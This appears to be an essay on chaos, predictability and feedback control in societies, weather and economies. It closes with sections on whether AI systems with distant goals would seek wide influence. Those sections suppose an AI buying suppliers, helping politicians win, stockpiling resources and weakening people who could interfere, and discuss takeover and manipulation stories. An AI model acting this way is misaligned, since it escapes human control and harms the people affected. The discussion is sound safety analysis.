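Groups of AI agents can be more easily swayed than groups of people. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated Music Lab with 13 language models, which judged the titles and lyrics of 48 newly generated songs. When the counts were visible but the songs were in random order, the results varied more between worlds for all 13 models than they had for people. When the songs were in order of popularity, the results for three of the models varied slightly less than those for people. The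 groups of agents were also less likely to recover from their mistakes. The comparison with people is rough because the songs and the task were different.

### The path of a bullet

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) restates the question of sensitive dependence in societies as whether one person can have a lasting impact on history, and leaves the answer to historians, who disagree. After Abraham Lincoln's murder in 1865, the British politician Benjamin Disraeli said that assassination had "never changed the history of the world".

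Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss?*, tested this statistically by comparing successful attempts to kill national leaders with failed ones. Comparing countries that had lost a leader with countries that had not would be misleading, because people try to kill leaders mostly in times of crisis. In one of their examples, Hitler escaped a bomb in a Munich beer hall in 1939 because he left 13 minutes before it exploded. Bad weather had kept him from flying, so he had to catch a train.

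Jones and Olken used newspaper archives to identify 298 assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. Their main analysis covers the 251 in which the attacker fired a gun, set off a bomb or otherwise used a weapon, since luck largely decides what happens after that. To check this, they compared countries where the attempt succeeded with countries where it failed, using eight measures from before the attack, including democracy, war and the leader's age. Only population differed significantly, and one such difference in eight could easily be chance.

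Countries where an autocrat died were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy by the following year than countries where an autocrat survived. Ten years later, they were 19 points more likely to be democracies, but much of that difference had disappeared after twenty years. Their later changes of leader were also 19 points more likely to follow legal procedures. In democracies, institutions stayed the same whether the leader lived or died.

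The results for war are less clear. A leader's death seemed to intensify small existing conflicts, and there is weak evidence that it shortened large ones. On average, it had no detectable effect on whether new wars began, though a particular assassination could still have started one. The data exclude Archduke Franz Ferdinand, whose assassination preceded the First World War, because he was heir to the throne and not the ruler.

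A few centimetres in the path of a bullet can therefore change a country's form of government for a decade. This amplification does not require chaos, because a small difference in the bullet's path can decide whether a leader dies, and an autocracy gives one person unusual power over its institutions. Jones and Olken also estimate that failed attempts, about three times as common as successful ones, have small effects in the opposite direction, so on average attempts hardly move countries towards or away from democracy. Much as in Park's argument about butterflies and tornadoes, accidents can decide individual outcomes but largely cancel out in the average.

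### What forecasts of lives and retweets leave unexplained

A failed forecast is weaker evidence of amplification than different outcomes in parallel worlds, because the forecaster may have lacked the right data. The Fragile Families Challenge, which illustrates this difficulty, drew on a study of thousands of American families with a child born around 2000. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes, and the organisers checked the predictions against data the teams had not seen.

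One outcome was a child's school grades at age 15. The teams had 12,942 pieces of information from the years between birth and age nine, and the actual grades of 2,121 children to learn from. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best entry had an R² of 0.19, which is only a little better than guessing the average grade for every child. The other five outcomes were also hard to predict.

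Lundberg and colleagues divide the expected squared error of any such prediction into two parts:

error = (variation among children with identical data) + (error in estimating the average for those children)

More training examples or a better algorithm can reduce only the second part. The first part, which Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible, is fixed only for a given set of questions, and better questions could reduce it.

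They interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the data had missed. One girl, Bella, had a happy childhood, but after the last survey before the prediction, her father died, her mother became depressed and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles had poor grades in the term that counted because he was attending online classes from the basement, where he played video games. His mother ended the arrangement and his grades recovered. Hennessey had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. In the interview, she described physical fights and said that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

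None of these stories is clear evidence that a tiny difference grew. A parent's death is a large event, Charles's bad term had no lasting effect on his grades, and Hennessey's case was partly a measurement problem. Richer data may help with such problems. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that AI models could use essays written by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their educational outcomes.

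In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to separate the effects of missing knowledge from those of luck. They used 852 million tweets from one month to predict how many times Twitter users would pass on a link. Their best model reached an R² of 0.48. How widely people had shared the same user's earlier tweets predicted this almost as well as all the other information combined, so more data of the same kind would probably not have helped much.

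Martin and colleagues then simulated 8 billion cascades on an artificial network of 7 million users. In this network, the forecaster could know exactly who had started a cascade and how infectious the content was, so any remaining error came from luck. When all content was equally infectious, at a level that matched Twitter, the highest possible R² was 0.93. When infectiousness varied by just 15%, the maximum fell to 0.60, probably because the most infectious items have the largest and most variable cascades. *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents* (Ormerod and Evans, 2011) could explain only 32 to 46% of the variation in cascade size in a different simulation, depending on the type of network.

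The luck in Martin and colleagues' simulation comes from random numbers, so the result shows how much noise could matter but not where real noise comes from. Their model also does not usually amplify a small event. When it is set to match Twitter, each retweet leads to only 0.2 or 0.3 more on average. At 0.3, one extra retweet leads to about 0.43 further retweets in total (0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 and so on). Most small events have little further effect, and a few reach a very large audience.

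### How far ahead political forecasts reach

Political forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead they extend, though researchers have measured this less precisely than for weather or GDP. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades scoring experts' political predictions and found that their accuracy declined towards chance about five years ahead, as he and Dan Gardner recount in *Superforecasting* (2015).

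AI forecasts also lose accuracy with distance, even over shorter periods. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scored AI models and prediction markets, where people bet on events, at different times before each outcome was known. Both generally became more accurate as the outcome approached. Some models beat the markets at longer ranges, but the markets reacted faster to late news. As with economic forecasts, outside shocks alone could explain why accuracy is lower at longer ranges.

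Forecasting accuracy also varies with the type of question. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), every model scored better on politics than on economics. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 prediction-market questions without letting them look anything up. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect. On recent questions, the four best models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. A forecaster who gave every question the same probability, the overall share of "yes" outcomes, would have scored 0.216. Only 34 of these questions were about geopolitics, and the four models' scores on them ranged from 0.102 to 0.229, too wide a spread to support a conclusion about that field.

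Those models were from 2025 and worked from memory. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that a team of the ten best AI systems statistically tied with ten professional forecasters on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals had led by 20 points per question in spring 2025, so at least some of the AI systems' earlier errors came from poor forecasting rather than from a limit on how predictable events are. The tie does not show how close either team is to any such limit.

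### Who gets born

The broadest claim about small events is that they affect which people will exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this claim famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he asked how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways or cars.

The argument starts with conception. Many millions of sperm compete to reach an egg, and each carries a different selection of the father's genes. A missed bus or a shower of rain can delay conception by a few minutes, which would almost certainly let a different sperm fertilize the egg. A delay of a month would change the egg as well. In either case, the child would genetically be a brother or sister of the one who would otherwise have been born.

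The changes then spread, because people constantly affect the timing of one another's days. If the number of people whose routines had shifted by a few seconds doubled every month, it would exceed 8 billion after 33 months, or after 33 years if it doubled once a year. Weather could spread the changes even faster, since a disturbance large enough to alter the weather around the world within weeks would also alter when people go out, come home and go to bed. Nobody has measured these rates, but at any plausible rate, the population a century from now would probably not consist of the same individuals as it would have without the initial change.

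A child conceived from a different sperm would be of the other sex about half the time and could differ in health, talents and temperament as much as siblings do. These differences could affect later events even if, as some philosophers may argue, a different sperm does not always mean a different person.

Small events can change who is born without changing population totals much. A couple who conceive on Tuesday instead of Monday still have one child. About 130 million babies are born each year, and if each baby's sex is independently random, the number of boys typically varies by about 5,700, or 0.004% of all births. Average income should be almost as stable if no single person has much effect on it.

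A few people do have a large effect, however, just as a few firms have thousands of customers. Henry VIII of England broke with Rome after the Pope refused to annul a marriage that had left him without a surviving son. The sex of each of his children depended on a single sperm, so chance at conception can affect how a hereditary monarchy is governed.

In the conception argument, a small event affects a distant outcome but gives a forecaster almost no information about it. A delayed bus today may determine who is alive in 2150, but knowing about the delay would not help anyone predict who those people will be.

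### The case for structural causes

Many historians and social scientists would reply that large outcomes have structural causes, such as geography, technology and the distribution of wealth, and would have come about anyway. The best evidence for this view is that some developments have happened independently more than once. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace each arrived at the theory of natural selection, and farming began separately in several parts of the world. If many people face the same problem with the same tools, removing one person may delay the solution but will rarely prevent it. Protestantism had already taken hold in much of Germany when Henry VIII broke with Rome, so England might have become Protestant even if Henry had already had a legitimate son.

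Structural causes also act on everyone at once. Like carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, they change the odds of an outcome without depending on any particular chain of events. Institutions can also limit the effects of accidents, as the democracies in Jones and Olken's data did when they lost a leader.

But repetition is good evidence only for things that happened more than once, and the First World War happened once. Some structural causes may also have begun as accidents. Jones and Olken cite research that traces modern institutions to a region's diseases or wind patterns. They also note that the data have not clearly supported the best-known structural theory of democracy, which attributes it to rising income and education.

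Hindsight makes structural explanations look stronger than they are. Salganik and colleagues point out that the more people know about one another's choices, the more they seem to agree, so success looks predictable afterwards. A critic who had seen only one of the eight worlds could easily have argued that its most popular song was bound to win.

### Who, when, which winner and what level

Whether premise 3 holds for societies depends on the type of outcome. Which individuals exist is the most sensitive outcome, and within a few generations it probably depends on almost everything.

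The timing of an event is usually less sensitive to accidents. Rival inventors often reach the same invention within years of each other, which suggests that losing one of them would delay it by years or decades, not centuries. An autocrat's survival can likewise postpone a change of government by ten years or more. Such accidents therefore affect when a change happens, but may not affect whether it ever does.

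Which contender wins depends on small events mainly when the contest is close or early choices influence later ones. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the US presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million, so bad weather in a few counties might have changed the result. A local storm could not have changed the result in 1984, when Ronald Reagan won 49 of the 50 states. Polls can often identify close contests in advance. We can therefore partly predict where small events will matter most, and the number of such places need not keep growing as the time horizon lengthens.

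Overall levels, such as population and average income, are the least sensitive to small events. Demographers can estimate how many 30-year-olds there will be in 2050 because all of them are already alive. The exception is a catastrophe that a few people could start or prevent. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. If he had reported an attack and his superiors had believed him, a nuclear war might have followed and reduced the world's population.

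## Controlling a system that cannot be predicted far ahead

Premise 4 concerns what an agent has to do about the things an outcome depends on. An agent that had to fix all its actions at the start would need to forecast everything that could upset them, which would soon become impossible as the horizon grew. But most agents can look again and adjust. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies such adjustments, shows that an agent can sometimes hold an unstable system in place for far longer than anyone can predict it.

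### Balancing a pole

When someone balances a metre-long pole on their palm, any lean doubles about every 0.18 seconds unless they correct it. Over a minute, that would multiply an error by about 10^100. To balance the pole blindfolded for a minute using hand movements worked out in advance, a performer would have to know its starting angle to about 100 decimal places, and an unexpected draught could still bring it down. Yet with practice many people can balance a pole for a minute by watching it and moving their hand whenever it leans.

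The blindfolded performer follows a fixed plan, so every error keeps growing until the performance ends. The other performer uses *feedback*, which means measuring the state repeatedly and correcting each error while it is small. Errors then have only a fraction of a second to grow, however long the performance lasts.

Sensitivity can help a controller, because small pushes have large effects. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott and Spano, 1995) calls it a paradox that the same sensitivity prevents long-range prediction and allows control with tiny disturbances.

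### Small nudges to a chaotic system

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in an earlier paper also called *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to control a chaotic system. Such a system typically has infinitely many periodic orbits, cycles it would repeat forever if it were exactly on one. These orbits are unstable, so the system comes close to one, follows it for a while and then drifts off. The controller chooses an orbit and waits until the system comes near it. The controller then slightly changes an adjustable setting so that the system's own motion carries it towards the orbit, and repeats this whenever the system begins to stray.

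Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, illustrate the method with a rule for numbers between 0 and 1:

x_next = r x (1 − x), with r = 3.8

The simplest orbit is the single value 0.7368, which the rule turns into itself. Near this value, each step multiplies the gap by −1.8, so a gap of 0.001 grows to about 0.1 in eight steps. The controller can prevent this by changing r for one step at a time. Boccaletti and colleagues' formula for the change comes to

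Δr ≈ 9.28 × (x − 0.7368)

If x is 0.001 too high, the controller raises r to about 3.8093, and the gap at the next step is less than 0.00001. It would have been 0.0018 if r had not changed.

The weaker the nudges, the longer the controller must wait before it can act. A controller that can change r by at most 0.01 can act only when x is within about 0.001 of the target. If the sequence spent equal time in every part of its range, it would take about 360 steps on average to come that close, and halving the largest nudge would double the wait. Boccaletti and colleagues describe targeting methods, which steer the system towards the orbit from further away and can shorten the wait by orders of magnitude. Noise sometimes knocks the system off the orbit, and the controller then has to wait for it to return. In Ott and colleagues' simulations, less noise made these escapes rarer.

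William Ditto and colleagues carried out the first experiment with this method in 1990, as Boccaletti and colleagues recount. They clamped a thin magnetoelastic ribbon, whose stiffness changes in a magnetic field, upright at its base and used an oscillating field to make it sway chaotically. They used 2,350 readings of the ribbon's position, taken once per cycle of the field, to find an orbit and measure how quickly the ribbon left it, so they did not need equations for the motion. They then held the ribbon on that orbit for more than 200,000 cycles, or about 64 hours, with nudges of at most 9%.

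This kind of control keeps a system on a path that it could already follow. Forcing it onto any other path would generally take much larger pushes. The ribbon experiment controlled a simple motion in a single object. In 2000, Boccaletti and colleagues still considered it an open question how to control patterns in systems that extend over space, such as turbulent fluids.

### Keeping Lorenz's fluid turning one way

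*Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor* (Miyoshi and Sun, 2022) introduces a way to test weather control on a computer. In a *control simulation experiment*, one simulation stands in for nature. The controller has no access to that simulation's exact state and must rely on noisy measurements and its own forecasts, as a weather service does.

One simulation experiment aimed to keep the fluid in Lorenz's three-variable model turning in one direction. The model takes about 75 time steps to complete a circuit. Every eight steps, the controller received measurements of a model run that stood in for nature, with a typical error of 1.4, and used them to update three forecasts, which it ran four circuits ahead. If any forecast predicted a reversal, the controller nudged the run standing in for nature at each of the next seven steps. It set the direction of the nudges from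 the difference between a forecast that reversed and one that did not; random nudges were ineffective.

With nudges of size 0.05, the fluid kept turning the same way for 8,000 steps in 39 of 40 runs. The nudges were small, since the model's state moves by almost 1 per step without them. The runs lasted more than 100 circuits, but no forecast needed to extend more than four circuits ahead. If errors double once per circuit, as in Lorenz's idealised rule, a fixed plan for the whole run would have required knowing the starting state to about 32 more decimal places.

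The controller still had to forecast some way ahead. It rarely succeeded when its forecasts reached less than two and a half circuits ahead, probably because a reversal takes 2.3 circuits on average to develop. Nudges of 0.5 succeeded in 21 of 40 runs, but nudges of 0.02 succeeded in only 2. Small nudges seem to work by accumulating. When Miyoshi and Sun left out the nudges that had failed to prevent a reversal on their own, control became much less successful.

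Measuring more variables did not always help. When the controller measured only X, the errors in its estimates of the state were almost three times as large as when it measured all three variables, yet it succeeded in all 40 runs with nudges of 0.05. Its less certain forecasts may have shown possible reversals more often, so that it acted sooner. Measuring only Z was not enough, since Z can be the same whichever way the fluid turns. But nudging only Z worked, so a controller does not have to act on the variables it measures.

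*Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) extended the method to a larger model. Small nudges also prevented extreme events in that model, even with observations of only part of the system.

### Simulated rain and a simulated cyclone

Realistic weather models have many more variables and contain storms that draw on far more energy than people can supply. In *A Control Simulation Experiment for August 2014 Severe Rainfall Event*, Maejima and Miyoshi simulated a storm that caused landslides and killed 77 people in Hiroshima. They ran 50 forecasts and based their nudges on the differences between the wettest and the driest, scaled down so that no nudge changed the wind by more than 0.1 metres per second. After an hour of nudges, the heaviest six-hour rainfall dropped from 210 to 118 millimetres. However, they had to alter every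 variable at every grid point, which they call "beyond human's engineering capability".

In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) restricted the controller much more, allowing it only to remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air within 500 kilometres of the centre of an idealised cyclone. Every hour, the controller updated 100 forecasts with new measurements, ran them one hour ahead, and calculated which small changes would weaken the storm by raising its central pressure from about 955 hectopascals towards 960. They tried six versions, which differed in the size of the area the controller could alter. All but the most restricted version weakened the cyclone over 72 hours.

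The best places to remove moisture were about 250 kilometres from the centre, on the side with the strongest thunderstorms, and these places moved around the storm as it developed. In some successful versions, the controller may have altered less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time. Sawada and colleagues cite an earlier study that judged it infeasible to weaken cyclones by cooling the ocean, which would mean cooling about 100,000 square kilometres. But the controller could choose such small areas only because it had measurements from the whole storm.

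The controller needed forecasts only one hour ahead during the three-day task, but the experimental conditions made control easier. It had accurate measurements every 10 kilometres, and its forecasts came from the same model that produced the storm, so they had no model error. The nudges were also strong, equivalent to cutting evaporation from the sea by 25 to 50%. Sawada and colleagues controlled one simulated storm, and say they did not aim to show that real cyclones are controllable.

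*Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control* (2024) reviewed the field and reported that nobody had yet controlled real severe weather. From the 1960s to the early 1980s, Project Stormfury dropped silver iodide into hurricanes from aircraft, but never established that this weakened them. A Japanese research programme now aims to find ways of reducing heavy rain by 2050, according to *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026).

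Miyoshi's *A duality principle for chaotic systems* (2026) points out that a very small nudge has a large effect only after the weather has become unpredictable, so the controller cannot tell in advance whether the effect will be good or bad. Miyoshi proposes choosing a target path that is easier to follow than the weather's natural one, then nudging the real weather to keep it close to that path. Forecasters already do the reverse when they use measurements to keep a model close to the real weather. The proposal is a mathematical framework, and nobody has shown that the real atmosphere has suitable paths that the available nudges could steer it onto.

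### Bits per day

Engineers have also worked out the least information a controller needs. In *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, Nair, Evans and colleagues ask what the lowest rate is, in bits per unit of time, at which feedback can stabilise a given system.

Suppose that an error doubles every day in one direction, and that a controller knows the system's position to within a range one metre wide. By tomorrow the range will be two metres wide. With one bit of information, the controller can learn which half of the range the system is in. That narrows the range to one metre again, and the controller can then push the system back towards its target. One bit a day exactly offsets the doubling, but the controller needs slightly more to reduce the error or cope with new disturbances.

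The *data-rate theorem* generalises this to any linear system of the form

x(t+1) = A x(t) + u(t)

where x is a list of errors, u is the controller's push and A is a matrix that describes how errors develop without a push. The eigenvalues of A, here a₁, a₂ and so on, are the factors by which errors in different directions multiply at each step. A direction is unstable if its eigenvalue has a magnitude above 1. To stabilise the system, the controller needs information at a rate R, in bits per step, that satisfies

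R > Σ log₂ |aᵢ|, summed over the unstable directions

At each step, the volume of possible states along the unstable directions is multiplied by the product of the growth factors in those directions, while R bits can divide it into at most 2^R parts. The controller can reduce the errors only if 2^R is larger than that product. Stable directions do not affect this requirement, because errors in them shrink without control.

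If errors double daily in each of n independent directions, every term in the sum is log₂ 2 = 1, so the controller needs more than n bits a day. With ten such directions, the requirements are:

| Length of task | Minimum rate with feedback | Total over the task | Extra decimal places per direction for a fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 10 bits a day | 70 bits | 2 |
| One year | 10 bits a day | 3,650 bits | 110 |
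| Ten years | 10 bits a day | 36,500 bits | 1,100 |

A fixed plan and feedback require the same total information about growing errors. A fixed plan requires all of it from the first measurement, which no instrument could provide for a year-long task, while feedback gathers it over a long series of crude measurements.

The theorem gives a minimum, and real controllers need more because much of what their sensors report is irrelevant. It also assumes that the link carries every message without error. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves that over a noisy link, each unstable direction needs its own reliable stream of messages. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), the same formula applies when a controller holds a nonlinear system close to a fixed point, but keeping the system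 within a wider region requires different results. For a chaotic system, the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents is a natural estimate of the required rate, but it is not guaranteed to be correct.

### What enlarges the footprint

In the theorem, the required rate depends on how fast errors grow and on how many unstable directions the goal constrains, but not on how long the task lasts. Sawada and colleagues' goal concerned a single number, the pressure at the centre of a cyclone. A goal of fixing the position of every cloud in the storm, even for only an hour, would have constrained far more directions.

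In a system that extends over space, the number of unstable directions grows with the size of the region to be controlled. Two distant patches of air hardly affect each other within a day, so each has its own unstable directions. If a patch 1,000 kilometres across has ten, a region twice as wide has about forty, and controlling all of it takes four times as much information per day. Controlling the original patch for longer does not increase the information needed per day.

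The agent must also watch for disturbances that approach from outside. It has to look as far away as they can travel before it can counter them. Groups of waves in the jet stream typically travel 2,200 kilometres a day, so an agent that corrects errors every hour needs a margin of about 90 kilometres. A weaker agent has to act earlier. If errors double daily and its strongest nudge is a thousandth of the effect it wants, it must act ten days ahead, and the region that matters over ten days covers the globe. Weakness can therefore enlarge the region an agent must watch, as a distant goal would in the original argument.

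### Sensors, speed, force and tolerance

Even sufficient information is useless to a controller that cannot act on it in time. If errors double daily and each correction arrives ten days late, an error of a millimetre grows to about a metre before the correction takes effect. Reaction delay also makes a pencil harder to balance than a long pole. The lean of a 15-centimetre pencil doubles every 0.07 seconds, so it grows about sevenfold during a human reaction time of 0.2 seconds, while the lean of a metre-long pole only doubles. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) presents a partial remedy for fast systems, calculating each correction one or more cycles before it is due. The sensors must then be accurate enough to allow a forecast across the delay.

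The controller also needs enough force. Suppose that an error doubles each day and the controller can then reduce it by at most one metre. An error of 0.9 metres falls to 0.8, then 0.6, then 0.2, but an error of 1.1 metres rises to 1.2, then 1.4, and keeps growing however good the controller's sensors are.

Feedback corrects errors only after they appear, so small errors always remain and the goal has to tolerate some deviation. A longer task also gives noise more chances to overwhelm the controller. If that happens once every 1,000 days on average, the controller has a 99% chance of running for ten days without a failure, but only about a 3% chance of running for ten years. This hardly matters if the controller can recover and the goal allows a brief lapse. If a single lapse would ruin the outcome, a longer task requires a more reliable controller, with better sensors or more force in reserve,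 but not necessarily control over a larger region.

### Which conditions fail in economies and societies

RIKEN, the Japanese research institute where Miyoshi works, announced his theory in *A New Principle for Controlling the "Butterfly Effect"*. The announcement mentions expected applications in economics but describes no tests of them. An economy lacks several advantages that Miyoshi's simulations had.

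The most obvious problem in controlling an economy is delay. Central banks steer inflation by feedback, but a change in interest rates can take a year or more to have its full effect on prices, while professional forecasts of yearly inflation are useful for only about three quarters. Economic data are also poor, since GDP figures arrive late and statisticians later revise them. Economists also have records of only about eight long business cycles to learn from, whereas Ditto's team learned how their ribbon behaved from 2,350 readings taken under constant conditions.

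Unlike air, people respond to attempts to control them. Traders anticipate a central bank's next move, and political opponents work to undo each other's policies. A nudge that worked once may therefore have no effect or backfire the next time.

Tolerance is the condition that economies meet best. A central bank with a 2% inflation target can miss it for a year or two, as many did in 2022, and still return to it. It can keep the same target for decades without forecasting prices decades ahead. If the economy shrinks small differences instead of amplifying them, control is easier still, because the economy has no unstable directions and the data-rate theorem sets no minimum data rate for stabilizing it.

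How much an agent would have to control in a society depends heavily on how detailed its goal is. Determining exactly who will be alive in 2100 would require controlling the timing of nearly every conception until then, but an agent could keep the population near a given level by responding to census figures and ignoring almost all of those details. Once an outcome has locked in, as party positions did in Macy and colleagues' experiment, the main obstacle is the force needed to change it, so an agent with little influence has to act near the start.

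Feedback fails when the first large error is irreversible. If Petrov's superiors had launched a nuclear attack in 1983, no later correction could have undone it. An agent determined to prevent nuclear war would have to watch every place where one could start, whether its goal was five years of peace or fifty.

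## What a longer horizon requires of an AI system's goal

Feedback can keep some systems on course for decades, so an AI system with a distant goal doesn't need to forecast decades ahead. According to Premise 4, it would still have reason to watch or influence more of the world than a system with a nearer goal. Whether it has such a reason depends on what it could gain by doing so and on whether its goal allows any result to count as good enough.

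### From a distant outcome to a wide reach

Suppose a capable AI system has to make sure that a company is solvent in twenty years. A fire at a supplier, a new law or a feud between two engineers could ruin the company, and many more such events have time to affect it in twenty years than in a week. The system therefore has reason to monitor more of the world. It may also have reason to take control of the sources of dangers it cannot foresee, perhaps by buying the supplier or helping friendly politicians win.

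This version of the inference is reconstructed from ideas that different writers hold separately. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman come close to it in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They call a goal long-term if it requires planning over large scales of time, complexity and number of agents, so their definition includes both a long horizon and a wide reach. They suggest that a plan to take over the world might require, for example, founding many companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret. They do not argue that a long horizon alone would make an AI system do any of this.

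### What matters, what to know and what to influence

The inference conflates what the outcome depends on, what the system must know, what it has reason to influence, and what it changes by accident.

The outcome probably depends causally on almost everything, since even a lorry braking outside the company's office today may determine whether a storm floods the warehouse in 2041. The system only needs to know the details that would improve its forecasts, and there are far fewer of those.

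It also has no reason to make the lorry brake. Suppose that doing so costs c, and that it improves the outcome by g with probability p and worsens it by g otherwise. The expected gain is

(2p − 1)g − c

If the system cannot tell which way the effect will go, p is one half and the expected gain is −c, however large g is. A flood wall is different because it protects the warehouse whichever storm arrives. The system has reason to influence things when it can predict the direction of their effects, even if it cannot predict events such as storms.

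The accidental changes an AI system makes to the future do not depend on the horizon of its goal. A system that only has to book a meeting for this afternoon disturbs next year's weather as surely as one with a plan for the next century.

### Limits on what intelligence can gain

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses the same facts about chaos to argue that there are limits to what an AI system could achieve. The paper defines a superintelligence as something with unlimited thinking power and memory that still has to obey the laws of physics. Such a system might do no better than people at noughts and crosses, which people already play perfectly. It might also do little better at predicting a chaotic system, because no amount of thinking makes up for missing measurements.

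AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) discusses a story that people sometimes tell about superintelligence. The AI system says something that makes a listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This sets off a chain of events too complicated for any human to follow, which ends with nanofactories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts calls such arguments ridiculous because some step in the plan would depend on something chaotic. That seems right if the AI system can't correct the plan along the way.

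Heninger and Johnson add that chaos in the brain may make people harder to manipulate, since even a superintelligence could not always predict their responses. AI Impacts puts the Lyapunov time of chaos in neurons at typically less than a second. This unpredictability may limit manipulation only weakly, because salespeople influence customers without simulating their neurons.

Heninger and Johnson also concede that the statistics of a chaotic system often remain predictable, and that a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. This matters because many goals concern statistics. A company's yearly revenue is the sum of thousands of purchases, so a manager can often forecast it without knowing who will buy what. In some systems, however, the statistics also change unpredictably, so Heninger and Johnson's ceiling applies to them too.

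Barak and Edelman make a similar argument about strategy. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They expect the AI engineers to be a great help but an AI chief executive to have a much smaller advantage over a human one, if any, because sophisticated forecasts lose their lead over rules of thumb as the horizon lengthens. If they are right, people who use AI systems with short-range goals could compete with an AI system that has a long-range one.

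Barak and Edelman's evidence includes average scores on the Swedish army's cognitive tests, where doctors and other professionals mostly scored higher than leaders. Doctors averaged 7.4, economists 7.0, and lawyers and judges 6.8. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, members of parliament 6.4 and mayors 6.2. The chief executives earned about three times as much as the doctors, so Barak and Edelman doubt that firms are simply failing to hire people who are clever enough.

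Another explanation, from AI Impacts, is that leaders also need charisma, and the most charismatic candidates are not always the cleverest. In the same data, however, chief executives of larger firms had higher scores, averaging 5.8 in firms with 10 to 24 employees, 6.2 in firms with 25 to 249, and 6.7 in the largest. If managing more people makes a job longer-range, as Barak and Edelman's definition implies, the longer-range jobs within this occupation went to people with higher scores. A commenter on their essay disputed the classification itself, arguing that scientists also pursue plans that take decades, such as the mathematician Richard Hamilton's programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture.

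AI Impacts partly accepts the argument. It holds that skill still matters at long range because good rules of thumb are hard to find and apply, but that each further increase in intelligence may help less. It considers Barak and Edelman's conclusion about competition unlikely, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

Barak and Edelman also doubt that training will produce AI systems with long-range goals. If every action might lead to a dead end, a system rewarded only at the end of a long task will rarely be rewarded. If that chance is 1% per action, the system would complete a 1,000-action task about once in 23,000 attempts. They therefore expect developers to train on short tasks. But a user can still instruct a system trained this way to pursue a distant goal, as researchers now do in simulated businesses.

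### Plans that need little foresight

AI Impacts points out that a skilled pinball player can beat the twelve-bounce limit without predicting more bounces, by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. A planner can likewise choose a route with few unpredictable steps. It can also use feedback where the system allows. AI Impacts notes that controlling the weather, for example, would take daily adjustments.

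A third option is to gather things that help in most possible futures, such as money, spare equipment and allies. This requires little knowledge of which future will occur, and a longer horizon does make a difference here. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of ruining a plan each year. Over twenty years, the risk grows to 33%. Halving the yearly risk raises a one-year plan's chance of success by one percentage point and a twenty-year plan's by 15, so an agent with the longer plan can justify spending far more on protection.

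This restores part of premise 4 for a reason unrelated to chaos. The agent has grounds to hold larger reserves and reduce common dangers, but not to track ever smaller details. Its reserves may still worry everyone else, particularly if it protects itself by weakening people who could interfere.

### Penalties for changing the world

AI developers may want to limit the changes a system makes by accident or as a means to its goal. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, describes a system that completes its task with as few side effects as possible. If someone asked it to paint every car pink, it would not release self-replicating machines that kept multiplying after they had painted the cars. Proponents hope that "change little" is easier to teach than a complete list of everything people value.

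In Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, the general form is

U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R measures the system's impact, and μ sets how much impact counts. They put an upper bound on u, so that no amount of success can justify unlimited damage.

Chaos makes the impact penalty R hard to define. If R counts everything an action changes, nearly every action soon reaches the maximum score. When the penalty outweighs the value of the task, a system that can avoid the penalty by doing nothing will do nothing. When the task is worth more, the system will act, but the penalty no longer gives it a reason to prefer a careful plan to a reckless one. Arbital gives the example that if even a butterfly will eventually move all the air, the system might as well move the air in a way that is useful to it, even if that causes a hurricane.

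Penalizing a system for how far things move, rather than how many move, creates a different problem. Arbital suggests that the system might build a weather-control network so that its later actions could not disturb the weather. A rule meant to limit the system's effects would then give it a reason to control the whole atmosphere. Testing might not reveal this danger, because a system with a crude model of the world would predict that its actions affect only a few things. The penalty would seem to work until the system learned more physics.

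Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy is to compare probabilities. In their example, an AI system makes breakfast for an undecided voter on the day of a very close election. Because the voter has apricots instead of biscuits, they vote for Alice instead of Bob, and that vote decides the election for Alice. Armstrong and Levinstein would not call the breakfast's impact high, because any number of small events could have changed the result and nobody could have predicted which candidate the breakfast would help.

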